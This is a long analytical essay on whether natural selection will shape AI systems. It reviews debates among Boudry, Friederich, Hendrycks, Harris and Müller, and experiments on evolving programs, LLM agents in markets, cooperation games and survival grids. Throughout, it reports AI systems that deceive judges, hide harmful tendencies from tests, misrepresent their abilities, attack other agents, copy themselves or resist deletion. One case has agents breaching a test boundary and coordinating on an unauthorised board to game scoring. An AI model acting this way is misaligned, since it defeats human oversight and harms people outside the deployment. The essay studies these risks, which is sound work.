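Companies choose which models to release, but competitors limit their choices. Boudry and Friederich concede that competition can lead to results nobody wanted, but use the history of aviation and nuclear power to argue that it needn't. Airlines compete on safety because passengers don't want to die. The bombing of a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Some critics of nuclear power predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. Nuclear power has instead become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, even counting its accidents and waste.

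Aviation and nuclear power became safer for somewhat different reasons. Airline passengers risk their own lives when they fly, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe plane. A reactor accident mainly harms the people who live nearby, and customers can't tell from their electricity whether it came from a safe reactor, so regulators had to do much of the selecting. Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who think that nuclear regulators went too far and held the industry back.

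Customers could select very effectively against AI failures that harm the customer, but hardly at all against those that harm other people. A company that buys a system for its accounts will notice if the accounts are wrong, and may change supplier. A system that helps someone attack a hospital, or that escapes from its developer, harms people who never bought it.

Regulating AI may also be harder than regulating reactors. A nuclear inspector can concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general AI system can fail in ways nobody has listed. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich accept both differences but see no reason why either would favour selfish systems. They are right that a gap in the rules lets good and bad systems through alike. Bad systems need some further advantage to spread,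 and they could have one when systems compete if those that break rules also get more done.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still decides what to train and release, but its decision now depends partly on what its rivals are doing, which is the pressure that Hendrycks describes.

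In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI acted as a careful breeder would, but it could do so only because the tests revealed the fault. We also can't infer from one decision what the company would do if a rival were about to release a similar model.

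Boudry also cites the writer Will Rinehart, who thinks competition is pushing companies towards better alignment. Each new generation of models tends to score higher on alignment tests, but the scores alone don't show whether the models are better behaved or better at the tests.

### What training selects

The engineer Eric Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that our intuitions about intelligence mislead us because every intelligence we have known arose through biological evolution. An animal lives or dies as a whole, so selection favours instincts that keep it alive. In machine learning, selection acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and no whole system is struggling to survive. Many AI products are also loose collections of models, and a single product may call on dozens of them for brief tasks, with no lasting entity behind them.

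In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry uses this argument against the claim that AI systems already deceive people. A moth with false eyes on its wings knows nothing about deception, but the genes for the pattern spread because it fools birds. A language model doesn't get copied more by fooling a user. When it writes something deceptive, Boudry thinks it is imitating deceptive people in its training data, just as it will declare its love in a romance.

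Drexler's description fits training well, but selection continues after training. Managers compare finished models and release the one that does best, and customers keep some products and cancel others, so both are choosing among whole systems. If a model wins such a comparison by telling the judges what they want to hear, then whether it is copied depends on how well it misleads them, even if it has no wish to survive.

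Boudry thinks a Darwinian account of deception would need deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations. He thinks the opposite is happening, because companies retrain their models when they notice deception. Retraining may well make deception rarer overall, but if companies correct only the lies they catch, the remaining lies will tend to be the hardest to catch.

Harris has built a mathematical model in which AI systems design their own successors and people, like breeders, decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. That amount is the system's fitness. Fitness doesn't have to rise, because nothing in the basic model stops each system from designing a worse successor.

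Long-run success depends on how well a whole line of descendants does. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the descendants' average fitness in each generation. Suppose one lineage's fitness alternates between 3 and 1, while another's is always 2. Every two generations, the first lineage multiplies by 3 and the second by 4, so their exponents are √3 (about 1.73) and 2. The second lineage eventually takes over, even though the first contains the fittest systems.

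With two more assumptions, Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest value any reachable system has. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every system must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only copies itself. Locked copies keep good designs from disappearing when later designs turn out worse.

Breeding gives people more of whatever they reward. Suppose human judges give one system 11 points for its real ability, and another 10 points for ability plus 2 more because it misleads them. The second system gets more computing power and has more descendants. Harris shows that when deception adds to fitness in this way, selection favours both ability and deception. He suggests awarding computing power for performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of by human judgment. This would remove the reward for misleading a judge, though a system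 might still cheat on an automatic test, as Volkswagen's engines were programmed to do on emissions tests.

### Feigned docility

The systems in Harris's model don't adapt their designs to the people choosing between them. A more capable system might work out what its developers are looking for and behave accordingly until they release it. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system with this much understanding would probably hide its selfishness. But they think the argument risks assuming what it sets out to explain, because such a system would already have to be selfish. For natural selection to produce this selfishness, AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish and deceptive in each of many generations, without developers ever noticing and selecting effectively against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect this.

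Hiding explains only how selfishness might survive selection, not where it came from, but selection never explains where a new variant comes from. A harmful tendency could first appear by accident in training. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidate systems have such a tendency. Testers reject the nine that show it during tests, but the tenth passes because the tests happen not to include the situation that triggers it. The proportion of harmful systems falls from 1% to about 0.1%. The remaining one escaped detection without having planned to hide, and repeating the same tests won't remove it.

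That system would stay rare unless its tendency helped it to spread. If it broke rules in a way that made it look more productive, customers might prefer it, and it could become common even though nobody wanted the trait. If the tendency brought no advantage, breeding would not favour it, and Boudry and Friederich's conclusion would stand. The circularity charge therefore doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on how often harmful behaviour improves the results that people can see.

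A system could also do great harm without evolving over generations. If it acquired a dangerous goal during training and hid it successfully, a single failure could be enough to cause that harm. Boudry and Friederich set this possibility aside because it wouldn't be natural selection, though they admit that the distinction would be little consolation in a catastrophe.

### If copying escapes human control

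In an ecosystem scenario, attempts to remove AI systems could make them harder to remove. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance. Suppose a million copies of a program are loose on the internet and 10 of them have a trait that helps them avoid deletion. Defenders delete 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones, leaving about 1,000 ordinary copies and 5 resistant ones. If the survivors multiply until there are a million again, about 5,000 will be resistant. A second, identical clean-up then leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and 2,500 resistant ones, so most of the remaining copies now have the trait.

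Boudry accepts this argument. He also thinks some AI systems will probably go feral one day, by accident or because someone releases them deliberately. But he doesn't expect a catastrophe. Computer viruses have competed with antivirus software for decades, and neither side has won for good. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He expects people to use docile AI systems to hunt down the feral ones.

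Parasites are a doubtful comparison because a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them. Feral AI systems would depend on people only as long as people ran the power stations and repaired the computers. If the systems competed with people for resources instead of living off people, the better precedents would be cases in which one species displaced another. Boudry himself mentions the large animals that our ancestors helped to wipe out in the late Pleistocene, but replies that those animals had nothing like domesticated AI to defend them. His optimism therefore depends on domesticated AI being loyal and roughly as capable as the feral AI it would be fighting.

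Feral systems would also start with the traits people had bred into them. One reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs are not wolves. They still wag their tails and would usually rather lick a person than bite one, because people bred their ancestors. A docile assistant that escaped might likewise stay fairly docile for a while. But a program that copied itself every hour could lose the trait much sooner than dogs would, because its generations would be much shorter.

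Müller and colleagues decline to predict how near this is. They cite experiments in which current AI systems copied themselves, and appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection. Since some experts think society could collapse, they want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Their original paper had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". When Boudry objected that the coronavirus had evolved for a long time in wild animals, they replied that they had meant that the routes by which new diseases reach people were known before the pandemic, and that stricter rules could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anyone had foreseen all of those routes.

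Boudry also thinks precaution has killed people. Opposition to nuclear power kept coal plants running, and several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over rare blood clots even though COVID caused far more of them. Such harms are a good argument against banning a technology just because someone can imagine a disaster, but a weaker one against a narrow ban on something with few benefits. Boudry himself supports banning the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

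Müller and colleagues want to go further, by controlling replication, treating variants of a model like genetic material, and changing the selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they want central human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". They set the standard so high because, as in the antibiotic argument, partial control would favour the systems that evade it. Rana and Singh object that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem is of little use to regulators until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

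People can no longer control every copy of every AI system, because nobody can recall the open models that people have downloaded. But a file on a disk doesn't copy itself, so a more practical threshold would be whether a running system can obtain another machine and start a copy of itself there without a person's approval. Regulators could test for that ability before release, and cloud companies could refuse to rent machines to customers they can't identify.

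## What evolving programs and groups of language models have done

For more than thirty years, researchers have let programs copy themselves without anyone approving each copy, inside simulated computers that the programs could not leave. The ecologist Tom Ray built one of the first of these simulated computers, Tierra, in the early 1990s. Each organism was a short program that copied its own code into free memory, and random errors changed some of the copies. Ray set no goal for the programs, but they competed for memory and processor time, and those that copied themselves fastest became common.

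Parasites soon evolved. They had lost the instructions for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. This made them shorter, so they could be copied faster. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that hosts then became resistant, hyperparasites exploited the parasites, and cheats invaded groups of cooperating programs. This was ecosystem selection, since nobody chose the survivors. But Ray wrote the first self-copying program, and parasites could use their neighbours' code only because he let every program read the whole memory.

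Avida, a later system, gave each program its own protected memory and rewarded it for solving logic problems. Some programs evolved the ability to solve complex problems. When hosts and parasites evolved together, their conflict repeatedly produced more complex functions. We learn less from Avida than from Tierra about evolution without human selection, because Avida's researchers chose which problems to reward.

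### Programs that a language model rewrites

Most random changes to a program break it, but a language model can propose changes that make sense. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini this way to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game. The programs, called warriors, share one memory and try to make each other crash, for example by overwriting an opponent's code. The researchers scored each warrior on how long it survived and how few rivals survived with it.

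Warriors that GPT-4.1 mini wrote without any selection beat an average of 1.7% of human-designed warriors. The researchers then ran a separate round of evolution against each of 294 human designs. For 96.3% of those designs, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But a typical evolved warrior could win or draw against only 27.9% of them, because it had adapted to a single opponent.

In a second experiment, with 96 starting opponents, each new warrior fought the earlier champions of its own line. Warriors now got better at fighting opponents they had never met, and one of them beat or drew with about 85% of human designs. Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in how they performed, though not in their code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. This convergence was weak and showed up only across many runs. If it also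 happens among commercial AI systems, competition could make rival products overlap more even when their makers share no code.

The researchers sorted the variants in each line by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and a new warrior competed only for the single place reserved for its type. When all variants had to compete for one place, evolution produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds. Separate niches helped because a poor warrior of an unusual type could survive and have excellent descendants.

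This was still selective breeding, because the researchers chose the score. The old champions also didn't change, whereas real competitors would have adapted in response.

### Selection in a market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) made agents' survival depend on payments. All 20 agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for any answer. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged agents 1 unit for each token they wrote.

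Each agent started with 1,000 units. When one went bankrupt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had Claude reword its prompt for a new agent. They did not give the payment rule to the agents or to Claude. To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the first market or use no more than 100 tokens in the second. At the start, the average agent lost more than 200 units a round in both markets, enough to bankrupt it in five rounds.

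| Condition (ten runs each) | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% and 94% | 312 and 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% and 10% | 309 and 160 |
| Random removal and copying | 38% and 67% | 310 and 383 |

The second market produced wrong answers even though it didn't reward them. Claude is much better at this kind of arithmetic when it writes out the steps, but the steps cost money, and successful prompts came to include orders such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder.

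Without selection, accuracy still rose by 29 points (last row of the table), although with ten runs that could be chance. Claude may tend to make prompts more thorough when it rewords them, which in Price's equation would be an effect of transmission. Part of the improvement in the first market may therefore not have been caused by the fines. The evidence for selection is stronger in the second market, where accuracy fell even though rewording alone seemed to raise it.

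Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless agents to the selfish systems that Hendrycks predicts. The agents fit his broad definition because they spread at their customers' expense, but they could spread only because the customers kept paying for wrong answers. Buyers can easily check arithmetic, but they may not find out for years that legal advice was bad. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of task. Its agents competed for the 20 places in the population, not for customers, and no agent's earnings reduced another's.

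Deception can also develop without selection among agents. Pilgrim and colleagues cite work by Ying and others in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. They came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Each agent learned from its own experience, but the habit would spread if operators copied the agents that won the most contracts.

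### Cooperation over generations

Several experiments have tested whether selection makes language models more or less willing to help one another. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave 12 agents 10 units each and paired them at random. One agent in each pair could give units away, and the other received twice as many. The same two agents never met again, but donors could see how the recipient had recently treated others. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model was tested in five runs.

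Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous in three of their five runs. Those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement, and cooperation declined in all five runs with GPT-4o. In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% of their units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This small initial difference may have determined the outcome, though five runs are too few to be sure.

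When agents could also spend units to punish others by taking units from them, the Claude agents did even better, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer units.

It is unclear how much of this was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Claude's cooperation could have grown even without selection, because Claude makes strategies more generous when it revises them. Vallinder and Hughes did not run a condition in which survivors were chosen at random, which could have separated the two effects.

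Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by copying agents unchanged. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Most of their tournaments began with two copies each of ten fixed strategies and two language models, for a total of 24 agents. After each of five phases, they multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average.

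In one tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, so most matches lasted only one round. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated on 2% of its moves, grew from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini, which cooperated on 96%, died out. When the chance of ending was 10%, GPT-4o mini grew from 2 copies to 3 and Gemini stayed at 2. This is what the theory of reciprocity predicts, since helping a partner benefits the helper only if the two are likely to meet again.

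When the chance of ending was 25%, the same models and strategies all kept two copies throughout. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this as a stable balance, but rounding may explain much of it. To gain a third copy, a strategy needed a score about 12% above average, because 2 × 1.12² is about 2.5, which rounds up to 3. A 5% advantage had no effect in this population, though it would build up in a large one. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

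Newer models gave similar results. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. He then simulated populations of 12 agents in which copies of some agents replaced others until only one type remained. Higher-scoring agents were copied more often. A type with no advantage would be expected to take over in a fraction of runs equal to its starting share of the population. The table shows how often the aggressive type took over in 500 runs when the models wrote their strategies from a direct request.

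| Model | Equal start | Equal start, with errors | Two-thirds aggressive | Two-thirds aggressive, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Selection worked strongly against aggression when agents always made the move they intended. When one move in ten was reversed, aggressive agents did much better, though still worse than chance would predict. This is probably because an accidental defection can start a feud between two agents that would otherwise have cooperated. Aggressive agents also did better when Claude first improved its strategies by criticising and revising them. They took over in 59% of the error-free runs that started with an aggressive majority, up from 12% without the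 revision.

GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model here, but OpenAI's model had been the least cooperative in the donor game, so these results don't support a fixed ranking of companies by how cooperative their models are. The difference could come from the game or from changes between versions.

Cooperation is harder in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. Users then tended to copy the choices of others who had earned more. In groups of 64 players, the larger of the two sizes tested, selfish instructions came to dominate and the groups did badly.

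One of their games shows why group size matters. A player can keep 1 unit or contribute it to a fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among everyone. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2 units, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. A contributor gets back 0.5 of the unit in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so contributing costs almost twice as much in the larger group (0.97 units instead of 0.5).

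The players were also anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't single out a cheat. The operator of a real platform might be able to identify and exclude cheats. Willis and colleagues present their result as a guide to where such pressures lead, but not to how soon any real population would get there.

### Scarcity and survival

Some language models attack others when resources run out, even without earlier generations of selection favoring attackers. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a grid where they used up energy, found more, and died if they ran out. The instructions gave the agents no goal but listed possible actions, including sharing energy, reproducing, and killing another agent to take its energy. Where food was plentiful, agents based on GPT-4o mini reproduced and their numbers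 grew exponentially.

In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%.

Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o's rate fell from five attacks in six to one in six, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami think the drop may show that the earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. The drop fits at least as well with a model that continues whatever story it is given, since people in survival stories often fight over food.

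They also told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that would kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in a third of these trials, compared with all trials when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed. An agent may turn back because it expects to die before it reaches the treasure, so turning back doesn't necessarily show that it puts its life before its task.

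Agents in this world could die and reproduce, but all agents in a trial shared the same model and instructions, so selection had few heritable differences to act on. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to human writing in the models' training data. If they are right, evolution would start from models that had already learned patterns of desperate human behaviour.

The kind of competition also affects how often agents attack. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9% to 14% of actions when language-model agents competed to stay alive. Agents made no attacks when every agent survived and competed only to reproduce.

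A direct test of niche overlap would keep the agents the same and vary only how far they needed the same resources. None of these experiments did that, but *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) comes closer. Learning programs competed under several kinds of conditions, and only the best performer in each round learned. Two programs with identical strategies hindered each other, and the population came to divide the conditions among its members, even without a bonus for specialising. The losers stayed in the population and found other niches, as finches do in character displacement. They might not last long enough to do that in a market where losers run out of money.

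### Worms and personas

Self-copying programs have spread across real computers since the 1980s. In November 1988, a worm written by the student Robert Morris reached thousands of machines within about a day. It could not improve as it spread, because every copy carried the same program. Some later viruses encrypt themselves differently each time they copy, so that antivirus software won't recognise them. Their underlying instructions stay the same, so the changes don't build up into new abilities.

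Malware improves over the years mainly because programmers write new versions and borrow tricks that worked. This is breeder selection by criminals. A language model could take over the programmer's role, and the Core War experiment suggests that even a small one can do so under ideal conditions. Kumar and colleagues could test thousands of variants against known opponents and discard the failures without consequence, but on the internet a failed attack may give defenders a sample to study.

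Chatbot personas already vary in ways that their copies inherit. Some users post them online for others to paste into their own chatbots, and people edit them as they spread. A persona that prompts users to share it, or that users become attached to, should spread further than one that is merely useful.

In the market experiment, the inherited material was also a short text, and it changed greatly within 25 rounds. But Pilgrim and colleagues knew which prompt descended from which and could compare their markets with random copying. A collection of personas from the internet shows only that people pass them on. To show that selection shaped them, researchers would have to trace their descent and test whether certain traits made people share them more.

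### Systems that might copy themselves

Unlike a persona, which needs people to paste it, a self-replicating agent would have to find its own machines. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the models' success rate on component tasks of self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. These tasks include obtaining access to a computer and copying a model's weights onto it.

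An agent is less likely to complete a whole replication than any one of its steps. If replication took four steps and an agent had a 60% chance at each, independently of the others, it would complete all four in only 13% of attempts. But if nobody noticed its failures, it could keep trying, and in ten independent attempts it would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. Copying is also only part of full replication. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accepted in their April paper that no known agent could fully replicate itself and that AI systems still relied on people to maintain them.

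An agent that copied itself perfectly would spread without evolving, as the Morris worm did. But language models can already rewrite prompts and programs, so heritable variation may be easier to obtain than a secure supply of machines.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents showed that AI systems can act together on a large scale without evolving. During a test of their hacking skills, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

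As METR describes it, this was coordinated action. Natural selection among the agents would have required some to be copied more than others because of differences that their copies inherited. The board could have allowed selection among methods rather than agents, if agents took up the methods that worked and ignored the rest. Whether that happened can't be determined from the number of messages alone.

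## Whether superintelligent systems would still be subject to selection

Agents that can coordinate an attack might one day stop natural selection among themselves. Boudry accepts in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection works as well in computers as in living cells, so being made of silicon wouldn't exempt them. But superintelligent systems could remove the conditions selection needs. One agent could prevent any rivals from emerging, or copying could become so accurate that no new variants appear. Systems could also plan their own development instead of leaving it to trial and error, or rivals could agree to limit their competition.

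### One agent that prevents rivals

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. He imagined a future in which people can run their minds as computer programs, called uploads, and copy them at will. Uploads that bought most of their mental skills from specialised modules, or gave up all leisure for work, might be more productive than the rest and gradually replace them. The winners might not be conscious, or might enjoy nothing. Bostrom claimed only that we have no good reason to be confident that this won't happen.

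A government could protect the less productive uploads with a tax. Suppose the two groups own equal amounts, and the workaholics' wealth grows by 5% a year while the others' grows by 4%. If the government moves 0.5% of the workaholics' wealth to the others every year, both groups' wealth grows by about 4.5%. But the wealth of a neighbouring country full of workaholics still grows by 5%. Selection now works between countries instead of between individuals, and the country with the tax slowly becomes poorer relative to its neighbour. A singleton has no such neighbour, so it can keep the tax indefinitely.

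Bostrom's singleton could be a machine, a dictatorship, a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce. It could allow experiments as long as it remained able to step in when one turned out badly. Some agents would still multiply more than others under its rule, but the singleton would decide which ones, so breeder selection would replace ecosystem selection.

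A singleton's greatest difficulty would be controlling what happens inside it. A world government, for example, might have thousands of agencies that compete for budgets. If the agencies that exaggerate their successes get more money, and new agencies copy their methods, exaggeration spreads even though the government has no rivals. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would have to stop internal developments from overturning its constitution. He expects it to do this with taxes and bans, but these work only if the singleton can tell which agents are dangerous.

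A singleton would also have to come into existence first. Until then, competition would continue, and it might determine who ended up in charge.

### Copying without errors

Selection needs variation, and accurate copying could remove the main source of it. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) objected to the claim that selection pressure exists wherever competitors with heritable traits share limited resources. He thought the important question was how much pressure there would be. A gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and complex adaptations need many such genes, each building on the last. Companies compete and go bankrupt, but they resemble their parent companies only loosely, and even with perfect inheritance they would have gone through at most ten generations. Yudkowsky therefore credited their complex features mainly to human intelligence.

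Yudkowsky then considered nanodevices, microscopic machines that build copies of themselves. Their makers could encrypt the building instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole text, and a mutant would almost never work. A fault could still pass from parent to offspring outside the instructions. For example, a robot arm that fails to grab a certain atom might build arms that also fail to grab it. He imagined a fault of this kind that happens to let a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000.

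That advantage is one part in a hundred million. A single device would need about 266 doublings to have as many descendants as there are atoms in the visible universe (roughly 10⁸⁰). At 1,000 seconds per doubling, ignoring travel and the supply of materials, this would take three days. The faster type would gain only about two parts in a million on the slower one before the atoms ran out.

An AI system could protect its goals in a similar way. Suppose it stores three copies of a file, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at any given position. If the system goes by the majority, it misreads that position only when at least two copies are wrong, a chance of about three in a trillion. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that advanced AI could store an institution's values digitally, correct errors and keep copies in many places, making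 the institution so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt it.

Two systems with identical files can still come to behave differently. Suppose both aim to protect people, and each later has to decide whether an uploaded mind is a person. Their experiences may lead them to different answers, and they will pass the difference on if they teach their successors what they have learned. They could prevent this by starting every successor from the original file, but the successors would then lack everything learned since. Bostrom makes a similar point about minds that learn, gain new abilities or exchange modules. He thinks that preventing every unwanted variant might require a society that bans individual experiments and never reorganises itself.

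Accurate copying also protects less against simple changes than against complex ones. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined nanodevices with a circuit that controls when they stop copying themselves. A single mutation that broke the circuit could produce a lineage that never stopped. That would be a disaster after one step of selection, rather than hundreds of generations.

### Lineages that differ from the start

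Even if every copy were perfect, selection could still act on differences among the originals. Bostrom points out that some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up their leisure if they became uploads. Preventing new variants would not stop their copies from becoming more common. By Fisher's theorem, which Harris reviews, average fitness without mutation rises until only the fittest of the original types remain.

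How long this takes depends on the difference in growth rates. Let p be a lineage's share of all resources, so that p/(1 − p) is the ratio of its resources to everyone else's. If it grows faster than the others by s a year, with growth compounded continuously, then after t years this ratio has become

p/(1 − p) × e^(st)

The ratio is 1 to 99 at 1% of the total and 99 to 1 at 99%, so it has to grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so the change takes about 9.2/s years.

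| Growth advantage s per year | Years from one in a billion to 1% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16,100 | 9,190 |
| 1% | 1,613 | 919 |
| 10% | 161 | 92 |
| 100% | 16 | 9 |

Even a faster-growing lineage that begins with a billionth of the world's resources needs less than three times as long to reach 99% as one that begins with a hundredth. Perfect copying doesn't slow this growth, and it makes the outcome more certain because the faster-growing lineage keeps its advantage in every generation.

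The formula assumes that the faster lineage can keep growing. Suppose it starts with 1 unit of resources and a slower lineage keeps a constant 99. The faster lineage would need 9,801 units to hold 99% of the total, so the total would have to grow from 100 units to 9,900. If only 300 units exist, the faster lineage can reach at most 201, or 67%, unless it takes resources from the slower one.

Yudkowsky argued that limited resources don't keep evolution going unless a large part of the population repeatedly dies and makes room for newcomers. In his example, a population of diamond nanodevices that consumed the Earth and then sat there would hardly evolve, because diamond lasts a long time. Superintelligent systems could also last much longer than animals, and a system that repairs itself doesn't free up resources for a successor.

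Bostrom distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. It may lose its resources and die out, or it may keep them while its share of a growing total approaches zero. Both outcomes count as selection, but only the first is competitive exclusion. He thinks the second would still be a great loss, because the faster-growing group would use up resources that could have supported better lives. He also doubts that the slower one could defend its property forever.

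### Foresight in place of trial and error

Boudry and Friederich end their paper by suggesting that natural selection is coming to an end. For billions of years it was the only source of complex adaptations. Then people began to breed animals, edit genes and redesign their laws and languages. Birth rates and infant deaths have fallen in many countries, and people and their livestock, which make up 96% of the mass of all mammals, no longer evolve entirely blindly. They reason that if human intelligence has already weakened natural selection this much, a much greater intelligence should weaken it further. They ask why superintelligent AI systems would put up with "a bumbling process" when they could design their own improvements. They call this reasoning tentative and speculative.

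Bostrom had instead explained the fall in birth rates as a temporary mismatch. Our instincts evolved before contraception, so we want sex and like children without trying to have as many descendants as possible. If technology and society stayed as they are, people would probably evolve a stronger wish for children or a dislike of birth control. On this view, family planning has changed which traits selection favours but has not stopped selection.

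Selection can act even on those who plan ahead. Suppose two equally large communities both plan their families carefully, but couples in one have two children and couples in the other have four. If all the children grow up and do the same, after four generations the second community is sixteen times as large as the first and makes up 94% of the total, though nobody planned that outcome.

Superintelligent systems might each choose their successors with great care while no one steered the population as a whole. Boudry and Friederich's argument is convincing about where new designs would come from, since a superintelligence would hardly wait for lucky mutations, but it is much weaker on which designs would become common. Boudry and Friederich concede that competition can lead company managers to results nobody wanted, even though managers have foresight too.

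Foresight can produce the results of selection before selection occurs. Bostrom suggests that powers which expect to lose to more productive rivals may give up their less productive activities in advance. A superintelligence that enjoyed art might stop making it because it predicted that rivals that made no art would overtake it in a century. This isn't natural selection, because nothing has multiplied or died yet.

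Borrowing would weaken selection among superintelligent systems, as it does among today's models, but the size of the effect depends on how quickly the weaker systems catch up. Harris gives an example in which the weaker of two lineages has 1/2 of the other's fitness in the first generation, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. If the two start at equal size, the weaker one is a hundredth as large as the other after 99 generations, although by then it is only 1% less fit. If the gap instead starts at 10% and halves each generation, the weaker lineage's share of the total levels off at about 45%.

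### Agreements and mergers

Bostrom doubts that competitive exclusion would work the same way among advanced agents as it does among animals and plants, because advanced agents could see where competition is leading and agree to stop it. A less efficient agent could join an alliance whose members might be able to prove that they will never leave, perhaps by letting others inspect their minds and control their motives. If the alliance won, the less efficient agent would be safe afterwards because its allies couldn't betray it.

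Bostrom regards a war between such alliances as wasteful, since the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton that the parties could have formed at the start. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, American and Chinese superintelligences jointly design a third system, Consensus-1, whose first task is to enforce a treaty. Rivals could also merge completely into a single system that pursues a compromise between their goals. Once two lineages have merged, no heritable difference between them remains for selection to act on.

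An agreement to limit growth depends on its parties' ability to detect cheating. Suppose a party with 10% of all resources secretly grows faster than the agreement allows. With an advantage of 1% a year, it would take 220 years to reach half of the total, so inspectors would have plenty of time to notice. With an advantage of 100% a year, it would take about two years, but the party would have to build factories and power stations at a rate that would be hard to hide. The greater danger may come from a party that saves up a hidden advantage, such as a new weapon, and uses it all at once.

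A treaty among the five largest systems doesn't bind a sixth built later, so the parties would have to control who can build or copy such systems. To do that, they would need much of the power of a singleton.

### Expansion into space

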